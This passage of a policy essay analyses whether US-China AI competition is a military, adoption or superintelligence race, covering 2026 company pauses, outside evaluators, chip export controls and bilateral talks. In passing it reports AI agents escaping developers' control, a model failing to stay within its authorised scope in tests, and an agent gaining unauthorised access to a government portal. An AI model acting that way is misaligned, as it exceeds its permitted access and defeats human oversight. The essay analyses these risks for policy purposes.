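Qian thinks the fear of losing survives because people mix up different kinds of advantage. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, for example, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and extra power cannot replace the advanced chips that China lacks. Of 100 leading Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at one in 2025, though people cite the famous researchers who have returned to China. When Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would make a slowdown acceptable, nobody had a clear answer. Without one, opponents of any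 rule can argue that it risks losing to China, however far ahead the United States is.

The risk that safety rules pose to America's lead depends on how much they slow its developers. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that the effect of such rules is so small that even its direction is uncertain. If America leads by one year, as Trump estimates, and Chinese progress continues at its present pace, a rule that slowed American developers by 5 percent would use up the lead in 20 years. A 25 percent slowdown would do so in four years, and a complete halt in one. The race is therefore a reasonable objection to a long unilateral halt but a poor one to a few weeks of testing. Chinese developers also learn from American models, so an American slowdown would probably slow them too and make the lead last longer.

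### Signs that China had joined a singularitarian race

Rendall and colleagues note that AI development still lacks the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. Some of the signs below come from their comparison. The most useful signs are those that a country focused on adopting AI would have little reason to produce.

| Sign | Why it suggests a race to superintelligence | Other possible explanation |
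|---|---|---|
| Leaders or a state plan make being first to superintelligence a national goal | China now has a finish line | Prestige, or imitation of American language |
| The state moves scarce chips from factories and consumer services to AI research | It is giving up adoption to gain speed | A temporary shortage |
| The state merges competing laboratories into one project | It cares more about one early success than about a healthy industry | Ordinary industrial policy |
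| The best developers stop releasing models and publishing methods | They are protecting a lead | They want more paying customers |
| Researchers on self-improving AI can no longer travel or publish | The state treats their work like nuclear secrets | Fear that foreign companies will hire them |
| Officials exempt the most advanced projects from safety rules | They accept more danger to finish sooner | The rules did not work |

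Moving chips and merging laboratories deserve the most weight as evidence, because both would damage the adoption drive that China has publicly promised. An official statement of the goal would matter mainly if funding followed it. Secrecy at a single company is weak evidence, since OpenAI and Anthropic also keep their best methods secret for commercial reasons.

New data centres, speeches by company leaders and high scores on public tests are poor indicators of a race to superintelligence, because they would also appear in a contest to adopt AI. More military AI would be evidence of a military race. If several of the signs in the table appeared together, they would be much harder to explain away than any one alone.

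China's goal can be checked in 2027, when its AI Plus targets fall due. If China missed its target because the state had moved computing power from industry to a few secretive laboratories, that would be strong evidence that its goal had changed. If the cause was that factories found AI unhelpful or too expensive, China would still be in an adoption contest, but doing badly.

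## Checking whether AI companies trade safety for speed

The race models predict that closely matched rivals will cut precautions to get ahead. AI companies offer a better test of this than governments, because several say openly that they want to build superintelligence and they publish many of their safety rules. The leading companies are also closely matched. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei's estimate that American companies at the frontier are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Amodei was explaining why a delay at Anthropic was a real sacrifice, so he had reason to stress how close the race is. But DeepSeek took only four months to respond to OpenAI's o1, which suggests that he did not exaggerate much.

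### Safety rules that depend on rivals

The best evidence for the prediction is Anthropic's February 2026 change to its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it requires as its models become more capable. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new version, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

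This resembles the version of Armstrong and colleagues' game in which all teams know each other's capabilities and a leader that is barely ahead takes almost no precautions. Anthropic's rule is milder because it removes only the commitment to pause, and the company still publishes reports on its models' risks. But in a contest where leads last a few months, a company may rarely have the lead that would require it to pause.

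OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 had a related clause. It allowed OpenAI to relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI announced the change and judged that it would not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. Anthropic's clause, by contrast, applies if a rival is close behind, no matter how careful that rival is.

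Both clauses show what the companies were willing to do, but not that either company has dropped a precaution because of a rival. California made a stronger accusation in November 2026, when it sued OpenAI. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, describing a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". No court has tested this claim, and a company can put growth first for reasons other than fear of a competitor.

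### The pauses of August and September

The companies have also slowed down, which the simplest race models do not predict. On 18 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it had paused some reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model learns by trial and error. EdexLive's *OpenAI pauses some frontier AI training as model capabilities accelerate* reports that the pause lasted two weeks and covered models OpenAI was preparing for release. OpenAI used the time to secure its research environments, look for weaknesses and expand its monitoring. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* adds that the company's largest planned training run remained on hold.

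*Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI again delayed training of its most powerful models in September. OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026). The pauses followed security incidents in which AI agents escaped their developers' control.

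OpenAI slowed down in response to bad news, before its rivals had agreed to anything. Fudenberg and Koh's model, unlike the original game, allows for this.

But the August pause was a small sacrifice. If capability doubles every four months, a rival improves by about 8 percent in two weeks. OpenAI also kept some smaller training runs going. It restarted the largest run on 28 August, according to its own *Path to Astra* (2026), and had begun to release its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, by early September. Shelving a finished model a few weeks before its release was probably a bigger sacrifice, because OpenAI had already paid to develop it.

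### Amodei's essay and the replies

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) calls for the whole industry to slow down. He argues that AI has started to speed up its own development and that safety work is not keeping up. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned AI agents could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. By pacing he means giving companies enough time to make each model safe and outside evaluators enough time to confirm it, not halting training.

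His plan has three steps. Each company would give a team of outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and governments would then seek agreements with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to the first step.

Sam Altman agreed that the industry should control the pace of frontier AI development and promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Elon Musk of xAI replied "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis of DeepMind also expressed support, according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the full plan.

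These replies are weak evidence of which game the companies are playing, because even players in a prisoner's dilemma would support a call for everyone to slow down. A company would provide better evidence by accepting inspection or by slowing down before the others do.

Companies may also be unable to agree on a slowdown even if they all want one, because competition law could treat the agreement as a cartel. OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether such an agreement would be legal, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). Amodei accepts that some forms of coordination would need government support.

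The government's first response was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump signed on 29 September with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, none of which limits how fast a company may develop AI. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, as NDTV Profit reported in *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement, List Four Steps...* (2026).

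### What the companies did by December

Anthropic gave outside evaluators more access than OpenAI did. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had started work with employee-like access. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have office space and can use roughly the same internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged documents or the design of the models. Anthropic may remove narrowly defined passages from METR's reports but cannot veto the findings, and METR may publicly object to the removals.

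Other evaluators have weaker rights. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) states that Anthropic and the consultancy Accenture each expect to spend at least $1 billion over five years on building up evaluation. One billion dollars is about 1.2 percent of the $81.3 billion that Anthropic raised by selling shares to the public in November.

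OpenAI named four assessors on 16 November: METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. They can use some of the same internal resources as its researchers, including source code and training data, and METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. But Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the access is much narrower than the "employee-like access" Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise. OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for such work and that it expects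 its relationships with the assessors to deepen.

Both companies had tried to control what evaluators could publish, partly to protect trade secrets. Rivalry therefore limits the inspections that would let competitors trust each other. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies can sustain restraint more easily when they learn sooner that a competitor has sped up. An evaluator with access to an ongoing training run could help them learn this much sooner, but only if it is allowed to report what it finds.

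On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic's February policy probably did not require the delay, and Amodei said that no incident had prompted it. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that Anthropic is also moving more than 100 technical employees from capabilities to safety work. The company is continuing smaller experiments, which will make up for some of the lost time, and it may extend the delay if its security is still not good enough in January.

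With a four-month doubling time, a rival can improve by about 27 percent in six weeks. A six-week delay would also use up nearly half of a three-month lead. The transfer of staff may hurt Anthropic more than the delay, because the company can start training in January but may not get those researchers back.

Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable models. Amodei wants legislation to require a longer wait of about 60 to 90 days at first, according to UA.News. How much a wait matters depends on how fast AI is improving itself. Suppose developers cannot start building the next generation of models until the wait is over. The table shows how much this slows them down for three different building times:

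| Days to build a generation | Slowdown from a 14-day wait | Slowdown from a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 13% | 50% |
| 30 | 32% | 75% |
| 10 | 58% | 90% |

A 14-day wait hardly affects ordinary development but could seriously slow an intelligence explosion. The table overstates the effect, because researchers can keep using the previous model while they wait.

OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, on the same day. It argues for limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. Companies would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before moving to the next level of capability. OpenAI also promised to publish regular figures on how well its models predict text, as a rough measure of their intelligence. Laboratories calculate this measure differently, so they cannot yet use it to determine reliably who is ahead.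 OpenAI does not say what should happen to a company that breaks the limits.

### Why they slowed down

**Liability.** A company that causes an accident may have to pay for it, while its rival does not. The race-or-pause example shows why this matters. Take two companies with *W* = 1, and let *L* be a penalty that falls only on the company whose AI causes a catastrophe. Against a racing rival, a company gains by racing if

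0.225 > 0.03*C* + 0.075*L*

Each unit of *L* deters racing 2.5 times as strongly as a unit of *C*, because a company that pauses avoids all of its own liability, but its racing rival may still cause the catastrophe.

However, owners cannot lose more than the company is worth. If the company is worth 0.5, the value of an even chance at the prize, the threat of bankruptcy lowers the *C* needed for a pause only from 7.5 to 6.25. This supports Mowshowitz's view in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that liability is vital but not enough on its own. The California lawsuit also came too late to explain the August pause, though OpenAI may have expected something like it.

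**Reputation.** *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes a "Race to the Top" in which careful companies attract better staff and rivals copy their practices. Amodei asks recruits who chose Anthropic for a particular safety practice to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. If he is right, safety slows companies less than it does in the models. But Amodei is describing his own strategy, and he admits that staying ahead to influence others also speeds up the field.

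Investors did not visibly punish Anthropic for the delay. Its shares rose 16 percent on the day of the announcement, but a stock index added the company and a broker recommended the shares that same day, so the rise is weak evidence of how investors viewed the delay.

**Fear of regulation.** Curi, Mills and Fried (2026) reported in *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* that OpenAI was asking others to slow the race before Amodei's essay appeared. A company that expects new laws has a reason to act early and influence what they require. David Sacks, a former White House adviser, has accused Anthropic of using fear to obtain rules that protect it from competitors. But Amodei's proposals would also bind Anthropic, and he opposes any law that would shield AI companies from liability. If fear of regulation explains the companies' restraint, they should show less of it when the threat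 recedes. Trump's refusal to slow down gave them that opportunity in September, yet Anthropic announced its delay two months later. By then, though, the balance of power in Washington was about to shift and calls for new restrictions were growing.

**Shared fear of catastrophe.** Executives who believe that *C* is high are in a trust dilemma and will slow down if they expect others to follow. This fits Amodei's emphasis on verification, a company moving first to show good faith, and OpenAI's decision to pause after seeing evidence of danger. But if any company could cause the catastrophe, fear of it gives each one only a weak reason to hold back alone. A unilateral delay makes more sense if the company also expects to influence its rivals.

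Some of the precautions would make commercial sense even without any fear of catastrophe. Anthropic is using the delay partly to protect its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and preventing their theft helps it keep its lead. An unreliable GPT-6.1 Astra might have damaged OpenAI's sales. Such precautions differ from the extra safety measures that, in models of an AI race, competitors are tempted to drop.

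Slowing down can also save money or free scarce chips. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that while Altman was discussing a coordinated pause with his staff, OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan because it was short of computing power. Reed Albergotti of Semafor argues that investors can see a path to profit more easily when companies stop spending ever larger sums on each new model. Because of these benefits, companies lose less by pausing than it appears, so the pauses alone cannot show how much speed they would give up for safety.

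Anthropic's delay is the hardest to explain by commercial motives alone, because the company was close to its rivals and says no incident forced it to delay. OpenAI's pauses fit several explanations about equally well. So close rivals don't always cut precautions, but the February policy and the disputes over evaluators show that competition still weakens the commitments companies are willing to make.

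### Revenue or superintelligence?

A company can race for customers without believing that the first superintelligence will settle everything. Suppose a company expects to finish three months ahead of its only rival, with a standard deviation of six months. Its chance of being first is 69 percent, and a six-week delay cuts this to 61 percent. If it wants only revenue, and a model sells for a year before a better one replaces it, the delay costs about 12 percent of one model's sales, and the company can try again with the next model.

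If the company thinks the winner takes everything, delaying means giving up eight percentage points of its chance at the whole prize. The delay is then worthwhile only if it makes the company's AI much safer, for example by raising the chance that the AI works as intended from 80 percent to more than 91 percent. A smaller improvement is enough if the company considers a disaster worse than losing.

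The two kinds of rival should also object to different restrictions:

| Decision | Company competing for revenue | Company in a singularitarian race |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to release its best model | Releases it soon | Keeps it for its own research |
| Who gets scarce chips | Paying customers | Researchers automating AI research |
| A delay in selling a finished model | Very costly | Acceptable if research continues |
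| A wait before using a model for AI research | Fairly cheap | Very costly |
| A rival finishes first | Competes on the next model | Expects to have lost for good |

This test gives mixed results. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* puts an automated AI researcher in the first of its three main goals, ahead of delivering the economic benefits of AI. A singularitarian racer would also work on the automated researcher first. But OpenAI has shelved a model and held back training runs, and it argues that competition helps prevent a concentration of power. Anthropic delayed the work that matters most to a singularitarian racer while continuing to sell its current products, though its 14-day wait is too short to be a demanding test.

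Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic is racing both to superintelligence and to higher safety standards, and that its presence encourages others to do the same. Amodei rejects a general pause partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He seems to care more about which political system gets there first than about which American company does. In the race models' terms, enmity would then be low among American companies and high towards China. Such companies could slow down together, but only while they believed their lead over China would last.

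## What each model recommends to governments, and the cost of choosing the wrong one

A government that expects only better weapons from AI needs different policies from one that expects the first superintelligence to give its owner lasting power over everyone else. These policies can conflict, so a government cannot simply adopt all of them.

### Policies for military competition

Nobody can win a military race for good, so each state tries to stay secure without making war more likely. It can agree with its rival to rule out a few uses of AI that both fear and keep competing over the rest. In 2024, for example, the United States and China affirmed human control over nuclear weapons. Each gives up little by doing so, because neither wants a machine to start a nuclear war. But this limit is hard to verify, because software and procedures inside a command post determine whether a person has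 to approve a launch. Such limits therefore work best for uses that a state would avoid even if its rival cheated.

A state benefits from testing its own weapons whatever its rival does. The danger is that schedule pressure leads developers to skip tests, and a government can reduce it by tying funding to completed tests. The Osprey's developers skipped planned tests because of a deadline. If their funding had depended on finishing every planned test, the same deadline would have given them a reason to do the testing.

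Crisis channels let one government ask another whether an incident was an attack or a malfunction. They cannot stop a battle between machines that ends in minutes, so they work better if both sides also limit what their machines may do on their own.

### Policies for an adoption contest

If AI is a general-purpose technology, public money is best spent helping people and organisations use it. In the earlier example of an army that needs ten years to rebuild its logistics, a training programme that cut that time by a fifth would save two years, four times the six-month lead in models. Governments can also pay for digital records and electricity supply, and make their armed services share data.

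KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that in November's midterm elections, voters from both American parties opposed unlimited data centre construction. Trump responded that communities should make the companies pay them. He also said he would not allow American companies to build data centres abroad. The general-purpose model gives little support for this ban, since a data centre abroad can spread American AI to foreign customers. The ban makes more sense if computing power at home could decide a race to superintelligence.

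China's diplomacy fits the general-purpose model better. The Daily Jagran reports that in July Xi offered to help developing countries build up their AI capabilities and warned that unequal access could create "new historical injustices". Countries that learn to use AI with Chinese models may keep buying Chinese services.

### Build a lead and spend it on safety

Training programmes and hotlines would not be enough in a singularitarian race. One strategy is to build a lead large enough to allow a slowdown at the most dangerous stage. Aschenbrenner has argued for this, and Ben Buchanan, who advised President Biden on AI, also links American leadership to safety.

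A developer with a twelve-month lead can use it for twelve extra months of safety work, either by pausing development for a year or by working at half speed for two. If the risk of catastrophe starts at 15 percent and halves with every six months of extra safety work, a twelve-month lead lowers it to about 4 percent, while a three-month lead lowers it only to about 11 percent.

The leader must know how long its lead is. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* quotes Trump's estimate of "at least a year, maybe a year and a half", while Amodei says the lead is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. A government that stopped for twelve months with a six-month lead would be overtaken after six months.

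Theft can also remove the lead. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) claims that all the leading American laboratories are "almost certainly CCP-penetrated", meaning that the Chinese Communist Party has spies or other access there. Outsiders cannot check this claim, but even occasional theft of the newest model would make the lead much shorter.

Finally, the leader must want to slow down. Rendall and colleagues doubt that the Trump administration would. If there is only an even chance that a leader uses its twelve months for safety, the average risk in the example is 9 percent instead of 4.

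### Deter a rival by threatening sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google head Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang, proposes a form of deterrence called "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state that saw a rival approaching dominance would disable the rival's project, first by covert sabotage or cyberattack and, if that failed, by bombing its data centres. If every state expects this, none gains by racing alone, and they can hold back without trusting each other. The paper recommends that governments make the steps of escalation clear in advance and build data centres away from cities.

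The threat is believable because a country facing a rival's superintelligence may fear it will soon be too late to act, as Mowshowitz argues in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*.

The weakness is that nobody can say exactly when a rival has gone too far. Sensors can detect a missile launch, but states would have to judge whether a rival is close to superintelligence. Suppose each of two states has a 5 percent chance per year of wrongly concluding that the other is about to succeed. Over ten years, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64 percent. Not every false alarm would lead to an attack, but each would occur when delay seemed dangerous.

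A state could also act too late. In the earlier example of shortening doubling times, the leader's advantage grows from 9-fold to 150-fold between months 16 and 19. An intelligence service that needed three months to confirm its suspicions would miss most of that growth.

Deterrence by sabotage also conflicts with building a lead. A country trying to lead wants laboratories that no spy or saboteur can enter, but deterrence depends on each side being able to disrupt the other's project. Fixing the weak security that *America's Superintelligence Project* describes would therefore help protect a lead but weaken the deterrence meant to keep the peace.

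### Agree on a pause and verify it

In a trust dilemma, both states prefer mutual restraint, so they have reason to negotiate. RealClearWire's *The AI Deal of the Century?* (2025) urged Trump to seek a deal with China that would prevent a race to dangerous superintelligence. Such a deal would need a way to catch cheating.

Inspections don't need to be perfect to deter cheating. In the race-or-pause example with *W* = 1 and *C* = 1, a state gets 0.50 if it keeps to a mutual pause and 0.56 if it cheats without being discovered. If the rival discovers the cheating early and races too, the cheater gets only 0.28. Cheating is therefore worse than keeping to the pause once the chance of early discovery exceeds 21 percent. Inspections have to be better when a government fears a catastrophe less. If it puts *C* at zero, the chance of early discovery has to exceed 71 percent.

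Advanced AI needs many chips, which inspectors can count. They could check what a random sample of chips in declared data centres is running. If 1 percent of the chips are running a forbidden project, a sample of 300 will include at least one of them 95 percent of the time. Sampling would miss undeclared data centres, so inspectors would also need records of chip production and sales, and would have to look for unexplained electricity use.

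Better algorithms would make a pause on large training runs harder to enforce every year. If efficiency keeps tripling annually, a forbidden project that needs 100,000 chips now would need about 11,000 after two years and 1,200 after four. The pause would therefore have to cover some research as well, or inspectors would have to search for ever smaller projects. Research is much harder to monitor, since a few people with ordinary computers can do some of it.

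Neither government seems close to such a pause. After the September summit, Trump said that the United States "is not going to be putting on brakes". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that he dismissed existential fears about AI as a "sick conspiracy" to help China, and that China's leaders and state-backed media called Amodei's warnings fearmongering meant to help the United States.

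### Share the technology in return for restraint

The model for this bargain is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957 to promote peaceful nuclear technology and check that nobody diverts it to weapons. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons agree not to acquire them and accept the agency's inspections in return for access to peaceful technology. Stafford and Trager consider a similar exchange between the leader and the laggard in an AI race.

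Such a deal can benefit both sides. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, if the frontrunner has an 88 percent chance of winning when both sides race, and *W* = 1 and *C* = 1, racing is worth 0.60 to the frontrunner and −0.05 to the laggard. If the laggard withdrew, the frontrunner could proceed slowly and safely and be sure of the whole prize, worth 1. It could give away almost 0.40 of the prize and still gain.

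The share the frontrunner must offer depends on how reliably inspections catch cheating. A laggard that races secretly while the frontrunner takes its time has an expected payoff of 0.26. If inspections always catch cheating and the sharing then ends, any share above 0.26 is enough to deter the laggard from racing. If they never catch it, the laggard can race and still collect its share whenever it loses, so the share would have to exceed 0.70, much more than the frontrunner would be willing to give.

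The laggard also has to believe that the leader will share the benefits of AI. A state that has gained a decisive advantage no longer needs anyone's cooperation, so the laggard has little reason to trust a promise to share afterwards. The leader would have to share along the way, but this could help the laggard catch up. The nuclear bargain had the same problem. In 1974 India tested a nuclear device with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Peaceful and forbidden uses are even harder to separate in AI, because a chip that runs a hospital's software can also train a forbidden model. The leader could reduce the danger by renting out access to its AI, which it can withdraw, rather than handing over chips or models. But the laggard would then be more dependent on the country it fears.

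### Chip export controls as a test

The case for export controls on advanced chips depends heavily on which model is correct. The United States licenses the sale of Nvidia's H200 to China but withholds newer chips. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department tightened the rules with an interim rule. According to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, it increases scrutiny of exports to several countries and restricts the remote access that lets Chinese companies use chips and servers rented in other countries.

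If the controls delay China by six months, this matters little in an adoption contest. With the S-shaped curves used earlier, the delay creates a gap in use of at most 1.4 percentage points if adoption takes 40 years, and at most 5.5 points if it takes ten. In a singularitarian race in which each doubling takes less time than the last, six months could be decisive. If the delay lengthens a lead from four months to ten, the leader's advantage at month 16 rises from 9-fold to 49-fold.

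Under the military model, the case for the controls is mixed. An autonomous drone needs a small chip, not a data centre, so the controls would barely affect its performance. They could slow intelligence analysis, planning and cyber operations, which use more computing power. But they could also persuade China that the United States means to keep it weak. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that China's foreign and commerce ministries opposed the November rules, which came out three days before the two presidents met.

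Brookings argues that the case for strict chip controls depends on whether superintelligence is imminent. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, called the decision to allow H200 sales "nuts", but Brookings replies that, without a clear path to superintelligence, strict controls may be ineffective and would cut American suppliers out of the world's largest chip market. It bases this on the claim that AI progress has plateaued, which Anthropic's figures on task length contradict. However, rapid progress does not show that superintelligence is near, so Brookings is still right to focus on whether it is.

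American officials disagree too. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has favoured selling chips to China, while Bessent takes a harder line. Trump wants to sell only "older chips" and warned that if America does not sell them, "they'll make them themselves". China already seems to be trying. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes Bessent on a "paucity of orders" for the H200 as China builds its own chips, though he thinks it is "probably many years behind". If he is right, the current policy earns American companies little and does not keep China very dependent on them, but China still lacks the best chips.

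Export controls also affect how easily a future pause could be verified. Inspectors can count chips more easily when a few foreign companies make them and keep sales records. If controls push China to produce its own, outsiders will know less about how many it has. The United States may gain time now but make an agreement harder to verify later. It could also offer to relax the controls in return for inspections.

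### The US-China AI dialogue of autumn 2026

The dialogue grew out of trade negotiations. China's commerce ministry says in a statement in Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue* that officials met in New York and Washington from 20 to 23 September and put Vice Premier He Lifeng and Bessent in charge. They had already held the first session, although Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* describes the talks scheduled for November as the first.

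Both governments announced the dialogue after Xi's state visit to Washington, which ended on 25 September. The White House and the Chinese State Council said, in almost the same words, that the two countries would exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI, meet again by or in November, and set up a channel for AI incidents. *Urgent* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, lists the same terms.

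The White House said that Trump and Xi had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", as Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports, and the ministry's own statements still use "artificial intelligence".

On 10 November Bessent described a fuller agenda. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* reports that he expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. He had earlier mentioned AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups.

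The presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to the Chinese account, Xi called for closer communication to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. Bessent was more specific the next day, announcing an agreement that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Global Times' account of the meeting mentions only Xi's general remark. Trump announced "joint guardrails" the same day as Bessent, but KJZZ notes that he did not say what they would be or when they would apply.

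| Term | American position | Chinese position | Model it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue on risks and benefits | Confirmed | Confirmed | Any, depending on the agenda |
| Channel for AI incidents | Confirmed | Confirmed | Military; singularitarian if it covers loss of control |
| Memorandum on military crisis communications | Talks confirmed | Agreed to sign one | Military |
| The name "super intelligence" | Says both agreed | Respects the American wording | None |
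| Exchange of methods for testing models | Bessent expected it | Not in the September statement | Singularitarian, if the tests cover loss of control |
| Human involvement in military decisions | Bessent says both agreed | Xi's reported remark is more general | Military |
| Joint guardrails | Trump says both agreed | Xi called for closer communication on safety | Too vague to classify |

Most of the specific terms fit the military model. None limits how fast either country develops AI or how much computing power it uses, and none lets inspectors into a data centre. The dialogue therefore implements none of the four strategies for a singularitarian race.

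What the military understanding covers also depends on which of Bessent's descriptions is right. He said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, but also that "no major military operation" should start without a human involved. The first description could forbid ship defences that fire at incoming missiles faster than a person can react. The second would permit them, along with a drone swarm that chooses its own targets after an officer has ordered the attack. Either could allow an officer to approve a machine's recommendation within seconds.

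The narrow version would fit American plans better. *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026) reports that on 30 September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones. A Senate bill meant to preserve human responsibility for military AI has not become law. The understanding would extend the 2024 principle from nuclear weapons to other major operations if China confirmed it, but neither side has described a way to check compliance.

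Bessent sees no conflict between this understanding and what he calls the "SI race", in which "we must stay ahead". His main reason is that American laboratories provide the best defence against cyberattacks that use Chinese models. This is an argument for a military race, because the need for defence never ends. Trump has made an economic argument, telling Fox News that he would accept "reasonable" rules provided they didn't "destroy trillions of dollars of value".

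The incident channel could matter under every model. If it cleared up half the false alarms in the sabotage example, the chance of at least one serious false alarm in ten years would fall from 64 to 40 percent. But it can do that only if both sides know when to use it. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear which incidents would qualify. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) adds that public statements do not say who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. In June an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government portal. The published terms do not say whether Washington would have to warn Beijing if an American agent did the same to a Chinese ministry.

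Having trade officials lead the dialogue is another weakness. It gives the talks powerful sponsors, but a quarrel over tariffs or chips could interrupt them. The trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

### What a wrong diagnosis costs

Some of these mistakes would do more damage than others. Suppose that better protection for AI models, records of chip sales and tests for loss of control cost 1 unit, and would prevent a loss of 100 if the singularitarian model is true. They are worth funding if that model has more than a 1 percent chance of being right. Most of them are also useful under the other models, since spies and faulty software are a problem in any contest.

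The same calculation does not justify racing. Racing can raise the risk of catastrophe if the singularitarian model is true, and may frighten a rival into starting a race if the model is false. A government that is unsure should therefore prefer reversible measures that its rival is unlikely to mistake for a bid for dominance.

The last two rows of the table concern mistakes about the game within a singularitarian race.

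| Policy follows | What is true | What is lost | Can the government recover? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military race | Adoption contest | Money goes into systems that the forces lack the skills to use | Yes, but training people takes years |
| Military race | Singularitarian race | Rules for weapons leave the development of superintelligence unchecked | Probably not |
| Adoption contest | Military race | The forces lack important weapons or defences in a crisis | Yes, if war does not come first |
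| Adoption contest | Singularitarian race | The state spreads today's AI while someone else builds a system that dominates it or escapes control | Probably not |
| Singularitarian race | Military race | Money and trust are wasted on a decisive prize that does not exist, while weapons testing gets too little attention | Partly; the rival may keep the forces it built in response |
| Singularitarian race | Adoption contest | Exports, foreign researchers and safety are sacrificed for a lead of little use | Partly; the rival may have started to race |
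| Prisoner's dilemma | Trust dilemma | Both states race although both would have kept to a pause | Only while a pause is still possible |
| Trust dilemma | Prisoner's dilemma | A state that pauses without good inspections loses to a rival that cheats | Only if it discovers the cheating in time |
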